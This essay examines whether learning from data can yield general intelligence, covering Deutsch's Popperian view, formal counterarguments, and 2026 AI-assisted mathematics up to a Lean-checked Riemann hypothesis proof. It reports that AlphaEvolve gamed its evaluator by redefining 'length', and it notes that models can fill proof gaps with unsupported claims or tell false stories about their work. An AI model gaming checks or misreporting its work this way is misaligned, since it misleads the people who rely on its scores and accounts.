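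Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems, and it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It found an arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions, a new record. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. A scheduling rule it discovered recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also reported a circuit for the company's next generation of AI chips and a 30% cut in errors when detecting genetic variants.

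The language model's proposals are conjectures in Popper's sense. They do not follow from any data, and most of them fail. Their quality depends on the model, which is relevant to step 4. Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one on a fairly easy problem, and that the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions on a harder problem. So training can at least make a program better at guessing.

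Deutsch told Naval that people use the failure of a bold conjecture to make a better one, and that existing systems do not do this. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives him some support. The researchers analysed 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve and found that the most common change was adjusting numerical constants. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. The researchers also took programs from partway through the mathematical runs and tuned their constants with a standard method, using only 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program did at least as well as the finished run.

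But the same study also contains opposing evidence. Changes to a program's structure were rarer than adjustments to constants but more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues also reran the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically recovered about 76% of the original score. Blind search, which Deutsch compares to monkeys at typewriters, would not repeatedly come that close.

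The criticism in these systems is much narrower than the conjecture. An evaluator returns a score and cannot check whether that score measures the right thing. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. One of the mathematicians, rather than the evaluator, discovered that the system had raised its score by creating a new type of list and changing the meaning of "length". Unlike the new meanings Darwin gave to old words, which solved the problem he was working on, this change only satisfied the evaluator.

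People supplied both the problem and the standard for judging solutions, and AlphaEvolve could not change the evaluator. The mathematicians often began without knowing exactly what to ask for. One wanted to slice a set of edges with as few hyperplanes (higher-dimensional versions of flat surfaces) as possible. The score barely changed until a solution was complete, so it could not guide the search. The mathematician and a member of AlphaEvolve's team discussed giving partial credit, though the mathematician warned that a 99% solution might look nothing like a complete one. They settled on a heavy penalty for missed edges. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which describes another project with AlphaEvolve, reports that revising such choices until they matched the mathematical goal took the most time.

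Hints also improved AlphaEvolve's results. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Georgiev and colleagues wanted the smallest such set in a grid of q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points proportional to q log q. Given the hint that leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, but not how to do it, AlphaEvolve found sets that did so. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that means leaving out about a million points instead of about 94,000.

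All this fits Thomas's view that the person supplies the intelligence, but programs are already taking over some of the person's work. Bäuerle and colleagues describe a language model that drafts the evaluator from a short description, and another assistant that looks for loopholes before the run starts. In a related problem in four dimensions, Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve's construction to Deep Think, Google's reasoning system. It produced a proof revealing a connection with elliptic curves that explained why the error in the formula grew as it did. The mathematicians checked the proof by hand. Deep Think did more there than fit a formula, though a Popperian can say that elliptic curves were an old idea and that people had asked the question.

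Georgiev and colleagues judged AlphaEvolve to be excellent at finding constructions within reach of current mathematics, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. Other systems went much further in 2026, but AlphaEvolve is not alone in needing a reliable evaluator. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that this whole approach works only in the parts of science that have such an evaluator. Mathematicians can check a proof with a program, but no program can tell whether a new account of dark matter explains anything. Physicists have no such test either. They argue about what would count as a good explanation while they look for one, and Deutsch has not shown that training could never produce a program able to take part.

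## Other arguments that learning from data cannot reach general intelligence

Several people who do not rely on Popper have argued that learning from data cannot reach general intelligence. They appeal to the theory of computation, the logic of hypotheses, the difficulty of certain search problems and the way neural networks fail on unfamiliar cases. If one of these arguments works, Deutsch's conclusion could be right even though his reasons are wrong.

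### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked Carnap's attempt to turn induction into a formal logic. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, reduces the attack to two conditions that a universal method of prediction should meet. The method should eventually detect every pattern a computer program can produce, and a computer should be able to carry out the method. Putnam proved that no method can meet both conditions.

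After n 1s in N digits, Carnap's rule from the urn example gives a probability of (n + 1)/(N + 2) that the next digit is 1. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes how to construct a sequence that defeats this rule or any other. The sequence starts with 0, and each later digit is 1 if the rule gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise.

| Digits so far | Probability given to 1 | Next digit |
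|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

The digits alternate forever. A child would notice this, but Carnap's rule counts the digits and ignores their order, so it never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half. An engineer could add a check for alternation, but another sequence would defeat the improved method, and the same would be true of every later improvement. Such a sequence is always computable, because a program can produce it by running the method and, at each step, writing down a digit to which the method gives a probability of one half or less.

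In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that learns every computable pattern. It gives every possible program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gets about one in a million. It predicts the next digit using the weights of the programs whose output matches the digits seen so far. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as completing the Bayesian account of learning.

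If a 10-bit program produces the sequence, the method's total loss never exceeds 10 bits, however long the sequence gets. Each time the method gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most ten times.

Putnam's argument fails against Solomonoff's method only because no computer can carry out the method. Some programs run forever without producing another digit, and no general procedure can identify all of them, so nobody can calculate the exact probabilities. The sequence that would defeat the method is therefore uncomputable too, and the method was meant to learn only computable sequences.

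Engineers can approximate the method by ending the search for programs after a fixed time. But Neth points out that for any approximation a computer can run, some sequence defeats it. The approximations also depend on the programming language. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, but someone could design a language in which the reverse is true. With Solomonoff's full method, the choice of language almost always stops mattering after enough data, but two approximations that use different languages can disagree forever. Sterkenburg concludes, much as the no-free-lunch theorems suggest, that every usable learning method needs an inductive bias.

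People face the same limit if they are computable. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) argues that if the brain gives rise to the mind, a Turing machine can simulate the mind. Deutsch agrees, which is why he thinks AGI is possible. A perfect simulation of a physicist predicting digits would then be a computable method, so it would fail to predict some computable sequence. Notebooks, computers and colleagues would improve the physicist's method but would not remove the limit. A program that predicted by conjecture and criticism would also fail on some computable sequence.

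Putnam's theorem doesn't depend on Popper being right, but it only rules out a learner that can predict everything, which people can't do either. A sequence that defeats a particular learner is also unlikely to occur unless somebody builds it using a copy of that learner. The limit depends on the kind of data as well. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) argues that a learner can eventually identify any computable function if it observes the computation as well as its results.

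Someone could still use the theorem against machines by denying that people are computable. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the principle that a computer can emulate any physical system. They argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because intelligent beings are complex systems whose behaviour we cannot model adequately, and because they act in open-ended surroundings where past averages are a poor guide. This argument would also rule out the kind of AGI Deutsch favours. But people cope with such surroundings without an accurate model of them, so the lack of one does not show that a program couldn't cope as well as people do.

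### Negarestani on purely inductive minds

The philosopher Reza Negarestani applies Putnam's argument to AGI in an essay for the journal Glass Bead, together with Hume's problem and a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but an emerald first observed after that date would have to be blue to be grue. The hypothesis that all emeralds are grue has passed every test so far, like the theory that bread will become poisonous at midnight. Negarestani notes that this is also a problem for Popper's account of corroboration, because people need some way to choose which hypotheses to test.

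Supporters of Solomonoff's method reply that people should prefer the simpler hypothesis, the one with the shorter program. Negarestani objects that their proof is circular, because it shows that the method finds the truth if a computable process produced the data, which is already an assumption about the world. He adds that a purely inductive agent can't justify trusting its records of the past either. Bertrand Russell had pointed out that the world could have begun five minutes ago, complete with false memories. People face the same problem, so it doesn't show that they have an ability that machines lack.

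Negarestani's criticism is narrower than Deutsch's. He criticizes researchers who equate general intelligence with prediction or compression, and he thinks a model of mind that combined induction with deduction and abduction (forming explanatory hypotheses) could have avoided the problem. His argument relies on Hume and Putnam rather than Popper, so it could still be sound if Popper were wrong.

The main stage of language-model training is close to what he has in mind, since predicting text well amounts to compressing it. But a trained model can also write out a proof or suggest a hypothesis. To apply his argument to the model itself, a critic would have to show that a program trained to predict can only predict, which is also the gap in step 4.

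### Larson and abduction

The computer scientist Erik Larson's 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* centres on abduction, which is reasoning from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. The American scientist Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the term for a third type of reasoning, alongside deduction and induction. *Abductive inference*, a TechTalks review of the book, gives the example of someone who goes outside and finds the street wet. Rain would explain it, but the sun is shining and the pavement is dry. The person then notices a street-washing tanker parked nearby and concludes that it wet the road. A deduction would start from the fact that a tanker had washed the road and conclude that the road was wet. An induction might start from many rainy days and conclude that rain usually wets streets.

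Larson argues that AI researchers have only ever built machines for deduction and induction. In the 1980s and 1990s some tried abductive logic programming, which he considers a variant of deduction. Later they tried Bayesian networks, which he considers a variant of induction. He thinks machine learning can only draw conclusions that are already "in the data, so to speak", while people guess from an effectively infinite range of possibilities. He also doesn't expect combining deduction and induction to help, because deduction, induction and abduction are "formally distinct" and the first two cannot together produce the third.

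Larson's argument is the closest in this section to Deutsch's, but it does not depend on Popper's rejection of induction. Larson accepts that induction works and denies only that it is enough for general intelligence. He also regards a good guess as a kind of inference that a future theory might describe, whereas Popper thought that no logic governed the discovery of hypotheses.

I don't think the formal distinction supports Larson's conclusion, because it classifies arguments, not the machines that produce them. A computer chip carries out simple fixed instructions, none of which is an abduction, but it can run a program that lists possible causes of a wet street, discards those that conflict with a dry pavement and ranks the rest. Presumably no single neuron performs an abduction either.

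Larson could reply that someone had to write the list, and that the hard part is finding a promising hypothesis nobody has listed, among more possibilities than any program could check. He is right that this is hard, but how well a trained system can do it is an empirical question. AlphaEvolve showed that a better language model can supply better guesses.

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) directly compares theories from people and AI systems on four tasks about the effects of race and gender, testing each theory's predictions against what actually happened. The AI systems' theories predicted the results more closely on two of the four tasks. The human theories had more accuracy for their complexity on four different measures, and the extra complexity of the AI theories did not make them more accurate. Four related tasks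 are a small sample, and success did not require inventing a new concept. Still, a system that could only repeat patterns from its data would have had trouble competing unless the data already contained the relevant patterns.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

The most ambitious of these arguments is a theorem by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that the mind is a form of computation and that a program could in principle reproduce it, but argue that nobody can find such a program in practice by learning from examples of human behaviour.

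Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes. Each one pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She wants a program that behaves in a human-like way, and van Rooij and colleagues make her task easier than a real engineer's:

- Her data contain no errors or sampling bias.
- She can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet.
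- A suitable program exists and fits in her computer's memory.
- Her method does not have to succeed every time.
- Her program only has to choose human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, of which four are human-like in a given situation. A random choice is human-like about 0.39% of the time. The program must beat this by a margin that can shrink as situations get more complex, but not too quickly. If the margin is 1/n², where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, then at n = 100 the program must choose a human-like behaviour about 0.40% of the time.

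According to the theorem, even this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in time that grows only as a fixed power of n. This relies on the standard assumption that no such fast method exists for a large class of hard problems. For n = 100, a method whose time grows as n² takes 10,000 steps, while one whose time grows as 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰.

The proof uses a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. Someone receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to say which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could solve it as follows:

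1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. Run the learning method on them several times.
3. Test the resulting programs on new strings.
4. If the best one clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that it does not.

Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist, because it would provide a fast solution to a puzzle that has no fast solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs greatly from people under careful testing. They add that engineers cannot get round the theorem by modelling one ability at a time, because a fast way of combining the models would solve the original problem.

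The argument does not draw on Popper, but it would support much of Deutsch's conclusion if it worked. However, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a serious flaw in it. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to learn from human behaviour, but step 1 of the proof gives it Hirahara's strings. Nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles those strings, and a method could work on one and fail on the other. To make the proof valid, van Rooij and colleagues would have to require a method that learns from any data a fast program can generate, and computer scientists have long known that no fast method can do that.

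Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that programs can already learn. The mathematics does not change if photographs replace situations and the names of objects replace behaviours. The proof would then imply that no program can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, although neural networks have done so successfully since 2012. It would even imply that no program can learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

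Van Rooij and colleagues presented their assumptions as making the engineer's problem easier than the real one. Most of them do, but allowing any data at all makes it harder. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure, which a learner with a suitable inductive bias can use. For instance, a record of people's chess moves reflects the rules of chess.

Language models, for example, do far better than chance when the situation is a passage of text and the behaviour is the word its author wrote next. This suggests that human data are much easier to learn from than Hirahara's strings, although text is only part of what people do, and success on passages of ordinary length does not refute a claim about what happens as n grows.

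Guerzhoy considers whether a different proof could work. People can follow algorithms, so perhaps some of their behaviour is as hard to learn as the output of a secret code. But he notes that people can do only short calculations in their heads. If they use paper and the data include their working, the learning problem may become easy. If the data leave out the secret key to a code, nobody could learn to predict the coded messages, but this shows little about intelligence. A sound proof would need to define human-like behaviour exactly and account for inductive bias. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning such behaviour is infeasible, not that it is feasible.

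Related results also apply to human scientists. Against Professional Philosophy's *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) describes a 2021 paper by Patricia Rich and three colleagues, including van Rooij. They found that even with perfect and complete data, inferring the mental processes behind people's behaviour is intractable, and in some cases uncomputable. Yet psychologists sometimes work out how part of the mind works. An intractable problem can have many instances that are easy to solve, and neither people nor machines need a method that solves them all.

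### Interpolation and creativity

A more common objection is that trained networks only interpolate, meaning that they fill in gaps between their training examples. In the earlier two-point example, the line y = 2x and the curve y = 2^x nearly agree between the two points, with values of 3 and 2.83 at x = 1.5, but at x = 10 their values are 20 and 1,024. An engineer who has chosen the wrong formula may not notice until the program receives an input far from its training data.

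Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, quote a textbook's statement that networks "do not extrapolate well outside" the space covered by their training data. They also mention that researchers altered pictures so slightly that people could see no difference, yet a network confidently classified a panda as a gibbon. They take this as evidence that the network had memorised statistical patterns without understanding what a panda is.

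The claim is easy to interpret for a curve, where one number can lie between two others, but much harder for text or pictures. Suppose a program describes each animal by a list of a hundred yes-or-no answers, written as 1s and 0s. If a new list differs from all the old ones, no weighted average of the old lists can equal it, so it never lies between them. In this strict sense, a network that correctly classifies a new list has extrapolated.

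Critics usually mean, more loosely, that networks succeed only on cases similar to their training data. But as Popper argued, things are similar only from some point of view. A new proof may use familiar steps in an unfamiliar order, so whether it counts as interpolation depends on whether one looks at the steps or their order. If every recombination of known ideas counts as interpolation, so does much of human science. Budd and Scarfe themselves ask whether all creation, even Shakespeare's and Newton's, is derivative.

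Their own theory is that creative people explore possibilities within constraints that come from understanding the subject, rather than searching at random, much like someone fitting together a puzzle while inventing its picture. People also have taste, which lets them recognise a good idea even when they can't produce one on demand or say why it is good. People can therefore generate many ideas and choose well among them.

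Budd and Scarfe think that current AI systems can often recognise good solutions, but that their judgement is shallower than a human's and people have to supply the constraints. AlphaEvolve fits this description because mathematicians wrote its evaluators and noticed when a high score was meaningless.

They also draw on the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley, who thinks that fixed goals hinder major discoveries because the early steps often look unrelated to the goal. YouTube, for example, began as a video dating site. Someone who wanted to build the world's largest video library might not have started with a dating site. Stanley recommends searching for novelty instead. Like Deutsch, he objects to fixed objectives, but his argument is about how searches get stuck and does not depend on Popper's theory of knowledge.

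None of this implies that training can never produce a creative system. Budd and Scarfe say a machine could be creative through a process very different from a person's. They claim only that the processes in current systems fail in revealing ways. That claim could be true whether or not Popper was right, but a better system could make it out of date.

People don't supply all their own constraints either. Scientists rely on experiments, instruments and critical colleagues to find out when an attractive idea is wrong. The remaining difference between people and networks is the depth of their taste. Developers already train networks to imitate people's judgements of quality, and Budd and Scarfe give no reason why the networks' judgements must always stay shallow.

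## What was predicted of language models and what they have done

The arguments so far are about what training could ever produce. Deutsch has also said what he expects from language models, and events in 2026 are relevant to some of those statements.

### What Deutsch expected

Deutsch told Naval that ChatGPT had surprised him, because he had expected to wait decades for a chatbot that good. He had been using it "since March" and had just tried its DALL-E image generator, which dates the conversation to late 2023 or early 2024. He used it many times a day, although he found it often very wrong. But he denied that it had crossed any threshold, and compared the improvement to changing to an electric car.

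Hall asked why Deutsch would not say that GPT-4 was improving in the direction of being a person. "I see no creativity," Deutsch replied. Naval then put to him the common argument that a network with little computing power memorises sums, but with more it develops an internal circuit for addition that nobody programmed, and can then add longer and longer numbers. Deutsch did not think ChatGPT learned mathematics that way. He said it could recite a definition of multiplication but could not simply carry it out. He added that "if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong". He thought they would not prove it "or anything like it", though they might do amazing things while trying.

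The Riemann conjecture, better known as the Riemann hypothesis, is a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. "They" most naturally refers to chatbots with more computing power, the subject of Naval's question. Deutsch did not say whether a proof by a chatbot and a mathematician together would count. He also did not say exactly which of his views a proof would refute, although Hall had just asked whether better chatbots are any closer to being people.

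Deutsch also made a smaller guess that anyone could test. He expected that ChatGPT, given the first sentence of *On the Origin of Species* and asked to continue in the style of a nineteenth-century scientist, would write a page of good English that added nothing to the sentence. This test is flawed because Darwin's book is all over the internet, so a model might produce the real next page from memory.

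In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a harder test. A future GPT-8 would have to work out a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile quantum theory with Einstein's account of gravity, and explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. The Decoder reports that Deutsch agreed this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He wants the story behind the theory as well as the theory because he thinks we know that people are general intelligences from their stories. A language model can write a plausible but false story about its work, so anyone applying the test would also need records of what the model did.

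In a 2025 interview with Sana Labs, Deutsch said that language models had made him perhaps twice as fast at writing, and that he expected AI to speed up progress as printing and the internet had. But he called its direction "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. When the interviewer asked what a sign of AGI would be, Deutsch said it would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, not something in a machine. A program with the property described there would be an AGI.

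These standards differ in what they require. Proving the Riemann hypothesis requires only a result, while Altman's test also requires an account of how the result came about. On the Sana answer, no achievement by a machine would be the sign of general intelligence. Deutsch may have meant only that he expects the theory to come first. If so, a machine that passed Altman's test could still persuade him.

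That same September, the vice chancellor of Mid Sweden University asked the mathematician Olle Häggström at a seminar whether a human or an AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026) recalls in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* that he thought AI more likely, though he said he could not be sure. People had struggled with the problem for so long that he expected any near-term solution to involve AI.

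### Two disproofs

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 by 10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs, and a very large square grid has about 2n. A finer grid can have more. If five steps of the grid make one unit, then each point is one unit from the points five steps along its row or column, and also from points three steps across and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point deep inside the grid then has 12 others at unit distance instead of 4, so a very large grid has about 6n pairs.

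With the best spacing, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n, at a rate of n^(1 + C/log log n) for some positive constant C. Erdős thought no arrangement could beat this rate. Physics World reports that OpenAI's model found that some arrangements do. The company says the model applied ideas from algebraic number theory to a geometry problem that looks elementary.

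Afterwards, people mainly checked the proof. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified it. Arul Shankar, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, said it showed that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". OpenAI published Shankar's comment in its own announcement, so it is not a random sample of expert opinion. Others, such as the mathematician and writer David Bessis, were more cautious.

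The Jacobian conjecture was settled in July. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another polynomial map undoes it by sending (x, y) to (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks small regions, and for the first map it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original one.

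A counterexample from the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude Fable 5 shows that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. It was announced in a very short social media post. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* recounts that the mathematician Stephen Smale put the conjecture on his 1998 list of problems for the next century, and that Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner were among those whose supposed proofs contained subtle errors.

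A counterexample of this kind is easy to check. One multiplies out the determinant to confirm that it is constant, then checks that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Finding the example was harder, and Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), thought it highly unlikely that anyone could have found it by brute force.

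### Expectations in the summer

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Fortune (2026) in July that AI could not yet create a delicate proof of 150 pages. Such a proof takes hundreds of steps, and language models tend to fill gaps with plausible but unsupported claims because, unlike a human colleague, they have no reputation to lose. One way round this problem is Lean, a computer language that Buzzard promotes, in which proofs are written in enough detail for a program to check every step and reject those that are not justified.

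Forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproven for much longer. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that as recently as July, the projected date of a proof was in the 2040s on Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions. It had moved to 2035 by the time the proof appeared. Mowshowitz adds that many forecasters on the site don't update their predictions continuously, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

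In August an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. Anthropic reported that, during the attempt, Claude improved a bound in a related problem from 41.6% to 67.2%. The resulting paper lists Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician, Ralph Furman, studied the result and related it to earlier work, and a fourth employee worked with Claude on a Lean version.

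Scientific American covered this attempt in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, which said that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. But the article also quoted the number theorist James Maynard, who thought that the paper seemed to supply a real new idea. An essay that month, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), granted that AI was producing stunning results at the level of PhD researchers but judged the models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

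### Navier–Stokes and the October papers

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity and pressure change over time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of its Millennium Prize problems, one of which is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite after a finite time. In a much simpler example of blowing up, a quantity v starts at 1 and grows at the rate v². Then v = 1/(1 − t), so it reaches 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99, and has no finite value at t = 1.

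On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that fluids obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on them. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. It also reported a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

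A computer check can confirm that the steps are valid, but it can't settle who thought of them. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out an approach that people had already chosen. That would still have taken an enormous amount of hard mathematics, but the result would be weaker evidence of independent invention.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution on 20 November, one that needs no outside force. They also relied heavily on AI, as Tao noted in a post about the result that month.

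In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. OpenAI withdrew the three preprints because of a sign error. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, Mowshowitz wrote that month in *New Math from OpenAI*. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer could check.

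The number of attempts in the October release is public, and most of them failed. This partly reduces a worry about the earlier successes, because when a company announces one famous result, outsiders don't know how many failures it left out. But people chose all 4,000 problems, so the release is no evidence about whether a model could find a problem worth solving.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and which mathematicians extend to complex values of s. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann saw that the zeros of this function govern how the count of primes fluctuates. He thought it very likely that all the zeros, apart from some trivial ones, have real part 1/2, but he did not pursue a proof because his paper did not need one.

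The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, predicts 78,628 primes below a million. There are 78,498, so the formula is off by 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million cannot exceed about 550, and this bound grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number you count up to. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

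Alpöge released a four-page note and a Lean library, but no paper. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that volunteers who unpacked the library found 175,187 files, containing about 17 million lines with no comments and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have written in total. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, the library proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

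Nobody has to read 17 million lines to check them. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that accepts a step only if it follows from fixed logical rules. A proof can still mislead people if, for instance, it proves a subtly different statement or exploits a bug in the kernel. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, went through four requirements in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint post of 21 November:

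1. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean. Alpöge used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in number theory had vetted.
2. The library has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. It has to prove that statement and not a lookalike. Two independent tools compared the two and found them identical.
4. Every step has to be valid. Lean's kernel and several checkers in other programming languages accepted the exported proof.

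Two of the checkers each come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. The maintainers concluded that they had full confidence in the result.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports separate checks that Rubinstein ran at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems relied on no unproved assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently of Lean's, checked the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on and found no errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran further checks, put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero.

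### A proof without an exposition

Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something nobody can understand does not deserve to be called a proof.

Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and several writers repeated the figure, including Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Three days later Alpöge said it had been a joke. According to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026), he apologised for the confusion, passed on Tao's advice not to put jokes in scientific papers, and admitted that his code was full of junk, though it compiled.

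Other people soon began to fill the gap. By 22 November Rubinstein had written a 265-page working guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, but it proves none of them outright, so readers still have to trust the Lean code for the hardest part.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. The compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. As Alpöge had predicted, the original could be massively simplified.

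*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three steps. The first and hardest shows that a certain sum over primes stays below a fixed chosen bound throughout some stretches of the number line, and that such stretches occur as far out as one likes. The second shows that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would push the sum above that bound, so there is no such zero. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function. A zero with real part 0.4, for example, would have a mirror image with real part 0.6, which the second step has excluded, so every zero the hypothesis concerns has real part exactly 1/2.

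### Who supplied which idea

Alpöge describes the collaboration in a note, much of which Mowshowitz reproduces. He writes that he decided to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and steered the work towards the corresponding situation for the real problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

His main example concerns a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis about counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every solution. In (x − 3)², for instance, 3 is a zero of multiplicity two. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if each solution is a zero of multiplicity ten, there can be at most 100 solutions.

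Mathematicians test for multiplicity by differentiating, and a whole number such as 7 can't be differentiated, so it is hard to see what multiplicity could mean for whole numbers. Number theorists already had a construction called a theta lift, which turns one highly symmetrical function into another. According to Alpöge, ideas from the simplified setting led the two of them to try linking theta lifts in a chain, with each link standing in for some of the missing multiplicity. He credits Claude with suggesting the length of the chain, and he expected the suggestion to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The length is about the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum up to a million would give about a thousand links.

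The timeline in his note runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with what Mowshowitz calls the Stepanov determinant, a result OpenAI announced on the day it posted its 722 manuscripts. So the work drew on existing theorems, a rival company's recent result, Alpöge's judgement about which analogy to pursue, and Claude's proposals. Alpöge says he has not mastered large parts of the argument. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge sometimes paraphrased Claude's summary of work he did not fully follow.

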